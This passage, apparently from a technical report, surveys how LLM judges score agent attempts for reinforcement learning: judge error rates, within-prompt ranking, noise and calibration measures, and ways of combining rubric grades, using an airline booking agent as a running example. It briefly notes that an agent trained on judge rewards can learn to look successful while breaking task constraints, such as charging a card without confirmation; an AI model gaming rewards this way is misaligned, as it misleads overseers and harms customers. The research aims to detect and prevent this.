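| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Agreement is 88.3%, and kappa works out at 0.74. The judge accepted only 3% of the incorrect answers (0.9 out of 28.0) but rejected 15% of the correct ones (10.8 out of 72.0), including some that were accurate but lacked detail.

Judges with similar overall scores can also make different mistakes. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 claims and their cited sources. The judges decided whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Six models proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed all 1,248, settling the 378 on which the models disagreed.

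The judges' F1 scores on factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with overlapping confidence intervals. F1 combines the share of accepted citations that are good with the share of good citations that the judge accepts. The false-negative rates varied much more, from 18% to 47%. Every judge was too strict on relevance, with pass rates between 42.9% and 72.0% compared with the correct rate of 79.3%.

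Price was a poor guide to quality. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but GPT-5-mini, the third-cheapest, did best on relevance. However, GPT-5-mini was also one of the six models that proposed labels, which may have helped it, and all the claims came from a single report with deliberately planted errors.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges misclassified 9% to 24% of agents' attempts at phone tasks. It recommends controlling false positives when a judge supplies rewards, because an agent can learn to look successful while breaking the task's constraints.

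The designer should set the pass mark for the judge before seeing the test results. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) required a kappa of at least 0.70 and at most 15% false positives, on both a development set and a held-out set of 30 items each. Its false-positive figure is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people rejected, whereas a false-positive rate is usually the share of bad items that the judge accepts. The two can differ widely. Suppose a judge reads 90 bad attempts and 10 good ones, and accepts nine of the bad and all of the good. It accepts 10% of the bad attempts, but 47% of the attempts it accepts (9 of 19) are bad.

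Papers also differ in what they call a positive. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies faults that judges miss in transaction agents, counts a missed fault as a false negative. In this report it is a false positive, because the judge accepted a bad attempt. The paper separates faults visible within one turn of the conversation from those that depend on earlier turns. An unconfirmed charge depends on earlier turns, because the judge must check whether the customer had agreed to it.

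Small samples leave the error rates uncertain. If a judge accepts one of ten bad attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 2% to 40%. If it accepts ten of 100, the interval runs from about 6% to 17%. When the agent rarely breaks a rule, the designer may have to search for violations or create them to get enough bad attempts for the test.

### Ranking attempts at the same task

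A judge can agree well with experts across a whole test set and still be poor at picking the best of four attempts at one task. For example, if simple bookings usually succeed and complicated ones usually fail, the judge correlates well with the experts overall just by scoring simple bookings higher. Telling simple tasks from complicated ones doesn't help with DPO or GRPO, because both compare attempts at the same task.

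Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four responses each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. The correlation fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, leaving only the differences between responses to the same prompt.

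To measure the practical effect, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible improvement the judge's choices achieved:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best responses} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

The judge recovered only 21% of the possible improvement, partly because of ties. It used only about 20 of the scale's 101 points and gave the same score to 67% of the pairs it could have separated.

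In one test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare responses directly raised recovery from 21% to 61%, although 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response that was easy to reject. But when Landesberg accounted for token use and had judges compare all pairs among four responses, they did worse than when they scored each response individually.

Easy test cases can hide a judge's difficulty in separating similar responses. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad responses to the main test, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, but the judge was no better at separating similar responses. A test for the airline judge should therefore include many close comparisons, such as B against C, not just easy ones such as A against D.

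GRPO compares several attempts by the same model, a setting Landesberg examined only in a pilot with 24 prompts. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge recovered 2.2% of the possible improvement. The sample is too small for a firm estimate, and another language model supplied the reference labels. In a larger comparison, all five judges had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. The best judge, GPT-5.2, still reached 0.70 within prompts and recovered 69% of the possible improvement. Landesberg estimates that recovering half takes a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42. The study covered only response selection, so its relevance to training is inferred from how DPO and GRPO work.

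### Order, length and planted faults

A designer can test a judge for some biases without expert labels by changing an attempt so that the correct verdict is known. *BabelJudge* (2026) takes a good attempt and damages a copy, for instance by adding pointless steps or a call to a tool that does not exist. The judge compares the two versions in both orders. It has a length bias if it often picks the padded copy, and an order bias if its choice changes with the order.

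The same method works for a judge that grades one attempt at a time. The designer could remove the customer's confirmation from attempt A, which should lower the rule-compliance grade, or add three more needless searches, which should lower only the efficiency grade. If the added searches raise the task-completion grade, the judge is rewarding length.

The order of the options can also matter when a judge reads one answer and chooses between verdicts such as "correct" and "incorrect". In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) found that without averaging over different orders, an ordinary judge lost 5.4 percentage points of accuracy on one benchmark and 8.8 on another, while a judge their company had trained to choose between options lost at most 0.8.

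### Repeated scoring

In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a test of agents, two runs of the same judge disagreed on 3.3% of 941 decisions, and each run disagreed with a human rater on 3.4% to 3.6%. Much of the judge's disagreement with people may therefore come from its own variation between runs.

Averaging several scores for the same response reduces this variation. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to score four responses to each of about 1,700 prompts and counted how often the correct response scored higher than the other three. Accuracy rose from 71.7% with one score per response to 81.5% with the average of eight, and most of the gain came with the first three. Part of the gain came from breaking ties, which counted as errors and fell from 20.4% to 4.5%.

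Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation in the judge's scores. Averaging eight readings still raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%. The responses in this test averaged only about 576 tokens, so the benefit could differ for long agent attempts.

### The signal-to-noise screen in the Thomson report

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters trained a model for legal, tax and news work. Many of the model's rewards came from judges, and expert review of every change to a judge's prompt, criteria or model would have been impractical. The team used repeated scoring as a low-effort first screen to reject judges whose scores were mostly noise.

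The screen uses a fixed sample of $P$ prompts with $N$ responses each, and the judge scores every response $J$ times. For each response $i$ to prompt $p$, the variance of its $J$ scores is $s_{p,i}^2$. The average of these variances measures the judge's noise:

$$\hat\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2 = \frac{\sum_{p,i} s_{p,i}^2}{P \times N}$$

The method next estimates the spread of scores within a group. Training uses one score per response, so the method draws one of the $J$ scores at random for each response and takes the variance across the group. The expected value of this variance, averaged over prompts, is $\hat\sigma_{\text{adv}}^2$. Averaging the $J$ scores instead would hide noise that is present during training.

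The spread of single scores has two sources: stable differences between responses, with variance $\sigma_{\text{comp}}^2$, and the judge's noise. Since the two variances add, subtracting the noise leaves the stable part. Dividing that by the noise gives the squared signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SNR}}^2 = \frac{\hat\sigma_{\text{adv}}^2 - \hat\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{\hat\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2} = \frac{\hat\sigma_{\text{adv}}^2}{\hat\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2} - 1$$

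A value near zero means the differences between scores are almost entirely noise, and a value near one means signal and noise are about equal in size.

Suppose the airline combines its three grades by giving task completion a weight of 50%, rule compliance 30% and efficiency 20%. Attempts A, B, C and D then score 4.6, 4.1, 3.8 and 2.6, with a sample variance of 0.72. Suppose also that regrading an attempt produces a variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of half a point. The squared ratio is 0.72/0.25 − 1 = 1.88, so the ratio is 1.37. (A real estimate would need many tasks, since four attempts are too few to measure a variance well.)

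Reliability expresses the same result as the share of the variance that comes from stable differences:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{0.72 - 0.25}{0.72} \approx 0.65$$

Averaging four independent readings divides the noise variance by four, to 0.0625, and leaves the stable variance of 0.47 unchanged. Reliability rises to 0.47/(0.47 + 0.0625), or about 0.88, but this takes four times as many judge calls.

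A designer can also use these figures to judge which gaps to trust. The difference between two single scores has a noise variance of 0.25 + 0.25, so its standard deviation is about 0.71. B leads C by only 0.3. If that is the true gap and the noise follows a normal distribution, scoring each attempt once would put them in the wrong order about 34% of the time. Averaging four scores for each would reduce this to about 20%. A leads D by 2.0, so a reversal is very unlikely even with single scores.

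Reliability depends on the attempts as well as the judge. If training makes the attempts more alike, so that the stable variance falls from 0.47 to 0.10, the reliability of a single reading drops to 0.29 even though the judge has not changed. A judge that passes the screen before training can therefore fail it later.

Averaging a judge's readings reduces random variation because high and low errors partly cancel, but it does not remove a bias that affects every reading. If the judge always adds a point when the closing message claims that the customer agreed, the average of four readings includes that extra point. Adding a second judge with the same weakness would not remove it either, which limits the protection a group of judges can offer during training.

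The screen counts such a bias as signal because it produces stable differences between attempts, so a judge that consistently preferred long answers could get an excellent ratio. Chen and colleagues therefore require agreement with experts separately. They state that the screen does not establish this agreement or replace later checks by experts and in training. They report that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during reinforcement learning, but they use it only to reject noisy judges and do not try to maximise it.

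### Calibration, Brier score and expected calibration error

A judge that gives probabilities is calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the attempts it gives an 80% chance of following every rule should follow every rule. A grade of 4 out of 5 cannot be calibrated in this sense until the designer measures how often attempts with that grade are good.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is one for a good attempt and zero for a bad one:

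$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) instead sorts the probabilities into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of good attempts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar o_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of attempts in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average probability, and $\bar o_b$ is the share that are good.

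ECE can be misleading on its own. Suppose eight of ten attempts are good. A judge that scores every attempt 0.8 has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16, although it does not distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Another judge scores the good attempts 0.9 and the bad ones 0.3. Its ECE is worse, at 0.14, but its Brier score is better, at 0.026, and it ranks every good attempt above every bad one. The second judge is far more useful for training because the first gives every attempt in a group the same reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore report ECE but do not use it to decide which of two judges is better on their fixed test sets.

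### When training needs calibrated scores

DPO uses only the ranking of attempts at the same task, while GRPO also uses the gaps between their scores. Most calibration methods never give a higher raw score a lower calibrated score, so they cannot correct a wrong ranking. Landesberg confirmed this by calibrating five judges. Their overall correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed, falling by about 0.3 percentage points.

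Calibration can still affect GRPO by changing the spacing between rewards. The task-completion grades of attempts A to D were 5, 5, 3 and 2, which gave C an advantage of −0.58. Suppose labels show that attempts with these grades satisfy the customer 90%, 90%, 80% and 20% of the time. Using those rates as rewards keeps the order the same but changes C's advantage to +0.34, so training now encourages C instead of discouraging it.

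Calibrated values matter most in three situations:

- **Thresholds.** A designer might keep only attempts with at least a 90% chance of following every rule. If the judge is overconfident, more bad attempts get through than intended.
- **Comparisons across tasks.** If the judge scores simple bookings more generously, a single cut-off selects easy tasks more than good attempts.
- **Mixing with other rewards.** A database check gives 0 or 1. If the judge's scores all lie between 0.8 and 0.9, they will have little influence when added to it, even at equal weight.

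### Replacing grades with observed success rates

*SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) calibrates grades for parts of an attempt and combines them with a reward for the final result. It first divides the attempt into subgoals, such as finding the right data or explaining what the agent cannot do. A small model then matches each subgoal to one of several hundred skill descriptions, built by grouping similar subgoals from earlier attempts. The judge, GPT-5-mini, grades the subgoal from 0 to 3 using the matched description, which includes a rubric and common mistakes.

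For each type of subgoal, the calibration step calculates how often the whole task succeeded after a grade of 0, 1, 2 or 3. If tasks succeed about as often after a 2 as after a 3, it raises the value of a 2. It lowers the value of any grade that overstates the chance of success. A lookup table stores the new values for each type of subgoal and keeps the grades in their original order.

In the airline task, suppose that 80% of attempts succeed after a grade of 3 for "find a suitable fare", 78% after a 2, 40% after a 1 and 10% after a 0. The difference between 3 and 2 then barely matters, while the drop from 2 to 1 matters a great deal, even though both gaps are one point in the original grades. The table could have quite different values for "obtain the customer's confirmation". Jiang and Ferraro describe the direction of these adjustments but do not give a formula for their size.

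GRPO training on about 10,000 mathematics and tool-use problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's overall score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, from 33.0 to 51.3. The reward gave the calibrated subgoal grades a weight of 0.3 and the final result a weight of 0.7. When the same judge graded individual steps without the skill descriptions, the overall score reached 44.6. On the multi-turn part, the score rose from 19.4 to 28.6 with step grades and to 33.3 with the full method. A 3-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 21.5 to 24.8 with step grades and to 30.8 with the full method.

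No experiment removed the calibration table alone, so the gain over step grades could come instead from the division into subgoals or the better rubrics. The result was also very sensitive to the weight on the subgoal grades in the reward mix, with an overall score of only 33.3 at a weight of 0.1 and 36.1 at 0.5.

To check that the judge stayed consistent, Jiang and Ferraro kept 20 fixed subgoals for each task type and had the judge regrade them five times during training. The grades changed for only two subgoals, both from tool-use tasks, and only slightly. This test detects changes in the judge but not in the kind of attempts it has to grade.

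Success rates also depend on what counts as success. If the airline checked only the final database, attempts where the agent charged the card without asking would succeed at least as often as those where it waited. The table would then give a low grade for "obtain the customer's confirmation" nearly the same value as a high one. Calibrating to a flawed measure of success can weaken a judge's correct verdict, so the measure has to include the rules the judge is meant to enforce.

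### Fitting a judge's probabilities to labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated a judge of mathematical answers and measured its accuracy while it was being used to train a policy. Their company, FuturixAI, built the judge by adding a trained output layer to a 27-billion-parameter language model. The judge reads a problem and an answer, without the reference solution, and outputs probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" without writing a critique.

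The first correction is for option order. The judge answers the question once with "correct" listed first and once with "incorrect" listed first, and the method averages the two probabilities for "correct". If they are 0.86 and 0.74, the average is 0.80.

The second correction, known as Platt scaling, passes the average $p$ through a curve with two parameters:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

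The logarithm turns the probability into log-odds, which can take any value. The parameter $a$ scales the log-odds, $b$ shifts them, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability. The researchers chose the values of $a$ and $b$ that made the correct labels most likely on 1,024 answers from four other models. They obtained $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$, and kept both fixed during training. The main effect is to lower the judge's scores: an average of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71, and 0.50 becomes 0.36.

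They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with the version of GRPO that subtracts only the group's mean, so wider gaps between calibrated probabilities produce larger updates. After 100 training steps, the policies had these scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Reward during training | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random reward | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge using the same base model | 75.5% |
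| FuturixAI judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The result with the FuturixAI judge was practically the same as with the answer key. The random reward barely helped, so the gain did not come merely from running reinforcement learning.

The evidence that better calibration improved the policy is much weaker. On 25,600 answers that each policy wrote during training, the FuturixAI judge had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the ordinary judge. But the 1.3-point difference between the resulting policies could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +3.1). The ordinary judge also had the same order averaging and its own two-parameter fit, so the experiment compares two ways of getting probabilities from a model, not a calibrated judge with an uncalibrated one.

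The FuturixAI judge was also somewhat better at ranking answers to the same problem, which may explain part of any real advantage. When only one of eight answers was correct, it put that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge. But in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, so better ranking could not help.

Calibration on one kind of problem did not always carry over to another. With the values fitted on mathematics, the FuturixAI judge had an expected calibration error of 0.142 on programming tasks. Refitting with 100 labelled programming answers reduced this to 0.090. The remaining error may be because a judge that reads code without running it misses faults that a test would reveal.

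The judge's calibration also depended on problem difficulty. It had underestimated how often answers were correct on the full problem set, but it overestimated this on hard problems. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained only on 1,758 problems that the policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts, and added partial credit for correct steps. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when it trained on the same problems with the answer key, although that gap could be due to chance.

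All these training results come from single runs with one small policy, on mathematics rather than agent tasks. The judge accepts at most 8,192 tokens, which many agent attempts exceed.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues more generally against reusing old test results. A judge's error rates can depend on the attempts it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. The paper proposes auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities and monitoring the results over time, but it has not yet tested this procedure with live judges. Training turns the policy into a different agent, so a designer who uses the judge throughout training would need to label new random samples of the policy's attempts, including those the judge accepted, and refit the calibration when the scores no longer match the labels.

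## Combining several dimensions into one score

DPO and GRPO both need a single ordering of the attempts at a task, so a designer with grades on several dimensions has to decide how to trade one dimension off against another. For the airline agent, the main question is whether a quick, correct booking can make up for charging a card without permission.

### Weighted sums

The usual rule multiplies each grade by a weight and adds up the results. The weights used earlier, 50% for task completion, 30% for rule compliance and 20% for efficiency, gave A 4.6, B 4.1, C 3.8 and D 2.6. The resulting GRPO advantages are +0.97, +0.38, +0.03 and −1.38. (These use the sample standard deviation, unlike the earlier advantages for single dimensions.)

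B gets a positive advantage, so training makes the whole attempt more likely, including the unconfirmed charge. A very high weight on rule compliance would change this. If the other two weights keep their ratio of 5 to 2, B falls below C once rule compliance counts for more than 36%, and below D once it counts for more than 60%. At that point, task completion counts for less than 29%, even though the system is meant to book tickets.

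### Vetoes

A veto overrides the sum when an attempt breaks a rule that no other quality should offset. For example, a veto could give a total score of 1 to any attempt graded 1 or 2 on rule compliance. This would set B's total to 1 but leave D's unchanged, because D's small slip received a 4.

| Attempt | Weighted sum | Advantage | B set to 1 | Advantage | B set to 2.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
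| A | 4.6 | +0.97 | 4.6 | +1.02 | 4.6 | +1.22 |
| B | 4.1 | +0.38 | 1.0 | −1.28 | 2.5 | −0.87 |
| C | 3.8 | +0.03 | 3.8 | +0.51 | 3.8 | +0.42 |
| D | 2.6 | −1.38 | 2.6 | −0.26 | 2.6 | −0.77 |

The veto makes B's advantage strongly negative, as intended, but it also shrinks the penalty on D from −1.38 to −0.26, although D is no better than before. B's new score lowers the group's average from 3.78 to 3.00, which is closer to D's score. It also raises the standard deviation from 0.85 to 1.57, so GRPO divides each attempt's distance from the average by a larger number. Setting B just below the worst remaining attempt, as in the last two columns, still puts it last and keeps more of the penalty on D. The two versions are equivalent for DPO because they rank the attempts in the same order.

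*Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, explains that dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation weights each group by the inverse of that deviation. This can distort training when the size of a reward reflects its priority. A large penalty for a serious violation increases the deviation, which shrinks every other difference in the group.

A veto also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge missed the customer's confirmation in A and gave A a 2 for rule compliance, the weighted sum would fall from 4.6 to 3.7, but the veto would reduce the final score to 1. Vetoes are therefore safest for rules that the judge, or a program, can check reliably.

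### When a wide spread overrides the weights

A weight controls a dimension's influence only if the dimensions vary by similar amounts. In the airline example they do, with standard deviations of 1.50 for task completion, 1.41 for rule compliance and 1.29 for efficiency. Suppose the judge graded efficiency from 0 to 100 instead, so that grades of 2, 3, 4 and 5 became 25, 50, 75 and 100. With the same 20% weight, the totals for A to D would be 14.0, 23.1, 18.0 and 7.2. These totals rank the attempts in the same order as efficiency alone, and A, the best attempt, would get an advantage of −0.23.

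Uneven use of a shared scale is harder to spot than mixed scales. If the judge were lenient and gave B a 4 for rule compliance, B's total would rise to 4.7 and overtake A's, even though A would still have the higher grade on that dimension.

*Decomposer* (2026) notes that when GRPO standardises only the combined reward, components with high variance can dominate both the reward and the advantage. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives a case with three rewards in which the third has a variance of 14.17, which is 91% of the 15.55 total that determines GRPO's divisor. The paper's remedy leaves the combined reward unchanged but calculates the divisor from the correlations between rewards, which do not depend on their scales.

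A more common remedy is to standardise each dimension within the group before applying the weights. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposed normalising the objectives to keep them on a similar scale, and *GDPO* (2026) added a second normalisation across the whole training batch so that advantages do not grow with the number of rewards. Applying only the first normalisation to the airline grades gives weighted totals of +0.55, +0.22, +0.04 and −0.82, whether the judge grades efficiency from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100.

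Standardising each grade separately also preserves distinctions that ordinary GRPO loses. Suppose two attempts each receive two pass/fail grades, and the first attempt fails both. The totals are 0 and 1 if the second attempt passes one, or 0 and 2 if it passes both. Ordinary GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in either case. With separate standardisation, passing both gives −1.41 and +1.41, a stronger signal than passing only one.

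The method has drawbacks. GRPO now inflates trivial differences on each dimension separately, so when attempts hardly differ on a dimension, the judge's noise can get that dimension's full weight. The batch step also changes the size of updates. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single dimension, this step multiplies advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$ when only $M$ of the $B$ groups in a batch have any spread. For example, advantages double when only a quarter of the groups have any.

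Standardising doesn't provide a veto either, since B still ranks above C in the airline example. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, makes the same objection. Under separate standardisation, an attempt with a goal score of 8 and a safety violation could get a higher advantage than a safe attempt with a goal score of 5.

### Letting the judge combine the criteria

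A designer can show the judge all the criteria and ask for one overall rating instead of combining separate scores with a set formula. *Rubrics as Rewards* compared the two approaches in July 2025. Explicit aggregation took a weighted sum of true/false verdicts, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for pitfalls. In implicit aggregation, the judge read the criteria and rated the whole response from 1 to 10.

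The experiment used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, with 16 responses per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The model was then tested on medical conversations (HealthBench, scored by physicians' criteria) and difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Reward | HealthBench score | GPQA Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating without criteria | 0.249 | 34.1% |
| Explicit, criteria by o3-mini | 0.256 | 33.3% |
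| Explicit, criteria by GPT-4o | 0.298 | 30.3% |
| Implicit, criteria by o3-mini | 0.311 | 38.6% |
| Implicit, criteria by GPT-4o | 0.319 | 36.6% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 0.316 | 37.8% |

Implicit aggregation did better with both sets of criteria, and the paper attributes this to the judge adjusting how it balances the criteria for each question. But implicit aggregation also used a 10-point rating instead of true/false verdicts, which may explain part of the gain. In a separate test of implicit aggregation, removing the weights made almost no difference (0.376 without, 0.372 with), so the judge may have made little use of them.

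In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on one holistic score also did better than one trained on weighted criteria, reaching 47.6 compared with 29.5, each averaged over three runs. The paper also shows how a weighted sum can be misleading. By one evaluator's grades, training on it raised coverage of the rubric by 5.5 points but lowered the score on physicians' criteria by 28.1.

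*Judging the Judges* (2026) reduces the dependence on one judge's overall impression by using two different models. Each model rates an attempt from 1 to 5, and its score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The method then combines the two scores, giving more weight to the judge whose probabilities are more concentrated. A variant leaves an attempt out of the GRPO update if the two judges differ by more than a set amount.

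Like any overall grade, the score doesn't show how the judge traded one criterion against another. The airline could still check for confirmation separately, veto any attempt that lacks it, and let the judge combine the remaining criteria.

### Group-wise rescaling and essential criteria

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps explicit aggregation but changes the scores before adding them. Its method, RLR³, trains models that answer questions about images. Programs check criteria with a definite answer, such as a time or a position in the image, and a judge grades the rest. Some checks give similar scores to responses of different quality. For example, a transcription with one mistake and one with ten can both score above 0.9, so the criterion hardly affects which response ranks higher.

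RLR³ therefore stretches each criterion's scores within the group:

$$\tilde s_i = \ell + (u - \ell)\,\frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the original score of response $i$, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the group. The lower limit $\ell$ is 0 if the lowest score is below a pass threshold and 0.5 otherwise. The upper limit $u$ is 1 if the highest score is above the threshold and 0.5 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 become 0.50, 0.67, 0.83 and 1. If every response in a group fails, no rescaled score exceeds 0.5, so the best failure does not receive the score of a full success.

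RLR³ adds up the weighted scores, then sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. High scores on additional criteria therefore cannot make up for an essential failure. Repetition loops and mixed languages also reduce the reward to zero.

Stretching the scores before testing the essential criteria can deny a reward to a response that did well on them. Suppose a response scores 0.92 on two essential criteria and other responses in the group score slightly higher on both. After stretching, both of its scores are below 1, so the criteria count as only partly satisfied and the response gets no reward. A designer copying this scheme could avoid the problem by testing the original scores instead.

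The untrained model averaged 73.5 over 15 image benchmarks. Training that checked only the final answer raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 on three sets of training data, while RLR³ raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on the same sets. Yu and colleagues did not test the aggregation rule alone, so the gains may also come from the method's detailed criteria and its control over what the judge could see.

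### Credit that depends on another criterion

A weighted sum treats criteria as independent, but some should earn credit only if another is met. In the airline task, charging the correct amount is worth little if the customer never agreed to the charge. Lv, Chen and colleagues call the error of awarding credit anyway "false credit propagation" (*Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, 2026). Penalties can have the same problem. A medical answer that omits a statement of uncertainty should lose points only if it gives clinical advice.

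Their method, GEAR, builds a graph of such dependencies once for each rubric and uses it for every response. Each link runs from a condition, called the parent, to the criterion that depends on it. The judge's score $p_i$, between 0 and 1, serves as the probability that criterion $i$ holds. GEAR works through the graph from the parents down and reduces each score according to how doubtful its parents are:

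$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

$\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of parents of criterion $i$, and $q_j$ is the adjusted score of parent $j$. The retention factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of criterion $i$'s score that is kept if parent $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights.

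Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to "charged the correct amount" but 0.1 to its strong prerequisite, "the customer confirmed first". The adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. If confirmation had scored 0.9, the adjusted score would be 0.83.

Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks and changed only how they combined the scores. Hard gating used the same dependency graph but removed all credit when a parent criterion failed. In another version, they wrote each dependency into the text of the criterion and used an ordinary weighted sum.

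| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum with rewritten criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Each figure is an average over the three benchmarks. GEAR also beat the weighted sum by 5.4 to 6.3 points under each benchmark's own evaluation procedure. Rewriting the criteria gave about half the improvement without a new formula, so it is a sensible first step.

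Hard gating did worse than no gating, which Lv and colleagues attribute to noisy judgements that cancel valid credit. Vetoes could have the same problem, and a mistaken veto removes the whole score, not just one criterion's share. RLR³ may suffer less because programs handle many of its checks. In the data that Yu and colleagues used to train their judge, 61% of criteria had a program to check them.

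GEAR cut a measure of unearned credit and penalties from 0.092 to 0.003, but it also removed much legitimate credit. Where the judge's scores indicated that both the parent and the dependent criterion held, GEAR kept only 27% of the dependent criterion's score, compared with 19% for hard gating. On 300 cases labelled by people, GEAR kept 65% of legitimate credit, compared with 23% for hard gating.

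The gain depends on having the correct links in the graph. On the medical benchmark, the correct graph scored 62.9, compared with 55.8 for randomly rewired links and 56.7 for the weighted sum. Two people checked 180 links and found 91.7% valid, but the check could not reveal missing links. GEAR also cannot represent alternatives, such as a rule that the agent must offer either a refund or a voucher. These experiments trained models to write answers, so they have not tested the benefit for agents.

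### Uneven gaps between pass and fail

Even with equal weights and no dependencies, some criteria count more than others because the judge's scores for passing and failing responses are further apart on them. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward gain $\Delta_k$ of criterion $k$ as the average score of responses that satisfy it minus the average score of those that do not. A criterion with weight $w_k$ has an effective weight of $w_k\Delta_k$. If the average scores for passing and failing responses differ by four points on one criterion and by one point on another, the first has four times the influence at the same nominal weight.

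Rescaling every criterion to the same gain made the ranking worse when Fan and colleagues tried it. They rescaled using the correct labels, which a designer would rarely have for every response. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

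To explain the result, they split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = B_{ij} + G_{ij} + E_{ij}$$

- $B_{ij}$ is the difference that would remain if every criterion had the average gain. It favours the response that satisfies more criteria.
- $G_{ij}$ is the effect of unequal gains. It is positive when the better response satisfies the criteria on which the judge is most decisive.
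- $E_{ij}$ is the remaining variation in the judge's scores.

Suppose three criteria have gains of 1, 1 and 4. Response $i$ satisfies the first two and response $j$ only the third. Ignoring noise, $B_{ij}$ is 2/3 and $G_{ij}$ is −4/3, so $j$ scores 2/3 higher despite satisfying fewer criteria. In the Mistral data, the judge's scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when $G_{ij}$ was positive, but only 86.4% when it was negative. Unequal gains therefore help with some pairs and hurt with others, so removing them also removes the benefit.

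Their alternative limits extreme scores so that a single very confident verdict can't outweigh several moderate ones. The method pools all scores in a group, across responses and criteria, and finds the best-fitting split into a low and a high cluster. It then clips every score to the range between the two clusters' medians. If the scores are −12, −10, −9, 3, 8 and 25, the medians are −10 and 8, so −12 becomes −10 and 25 becomes 8.

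Clipping raised the share of perfectly ordered groups from 75.3% to 77.2% on the first dataset. Switching to a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, without clipping raised it to 84.9%. Clipping had a clearer effect in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria each, using three runs per method. The model's WritingBench score, on a scale from 10 to 100, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores as rewards, to 48.5 with probabilities and to 52.2 with clipped scores.

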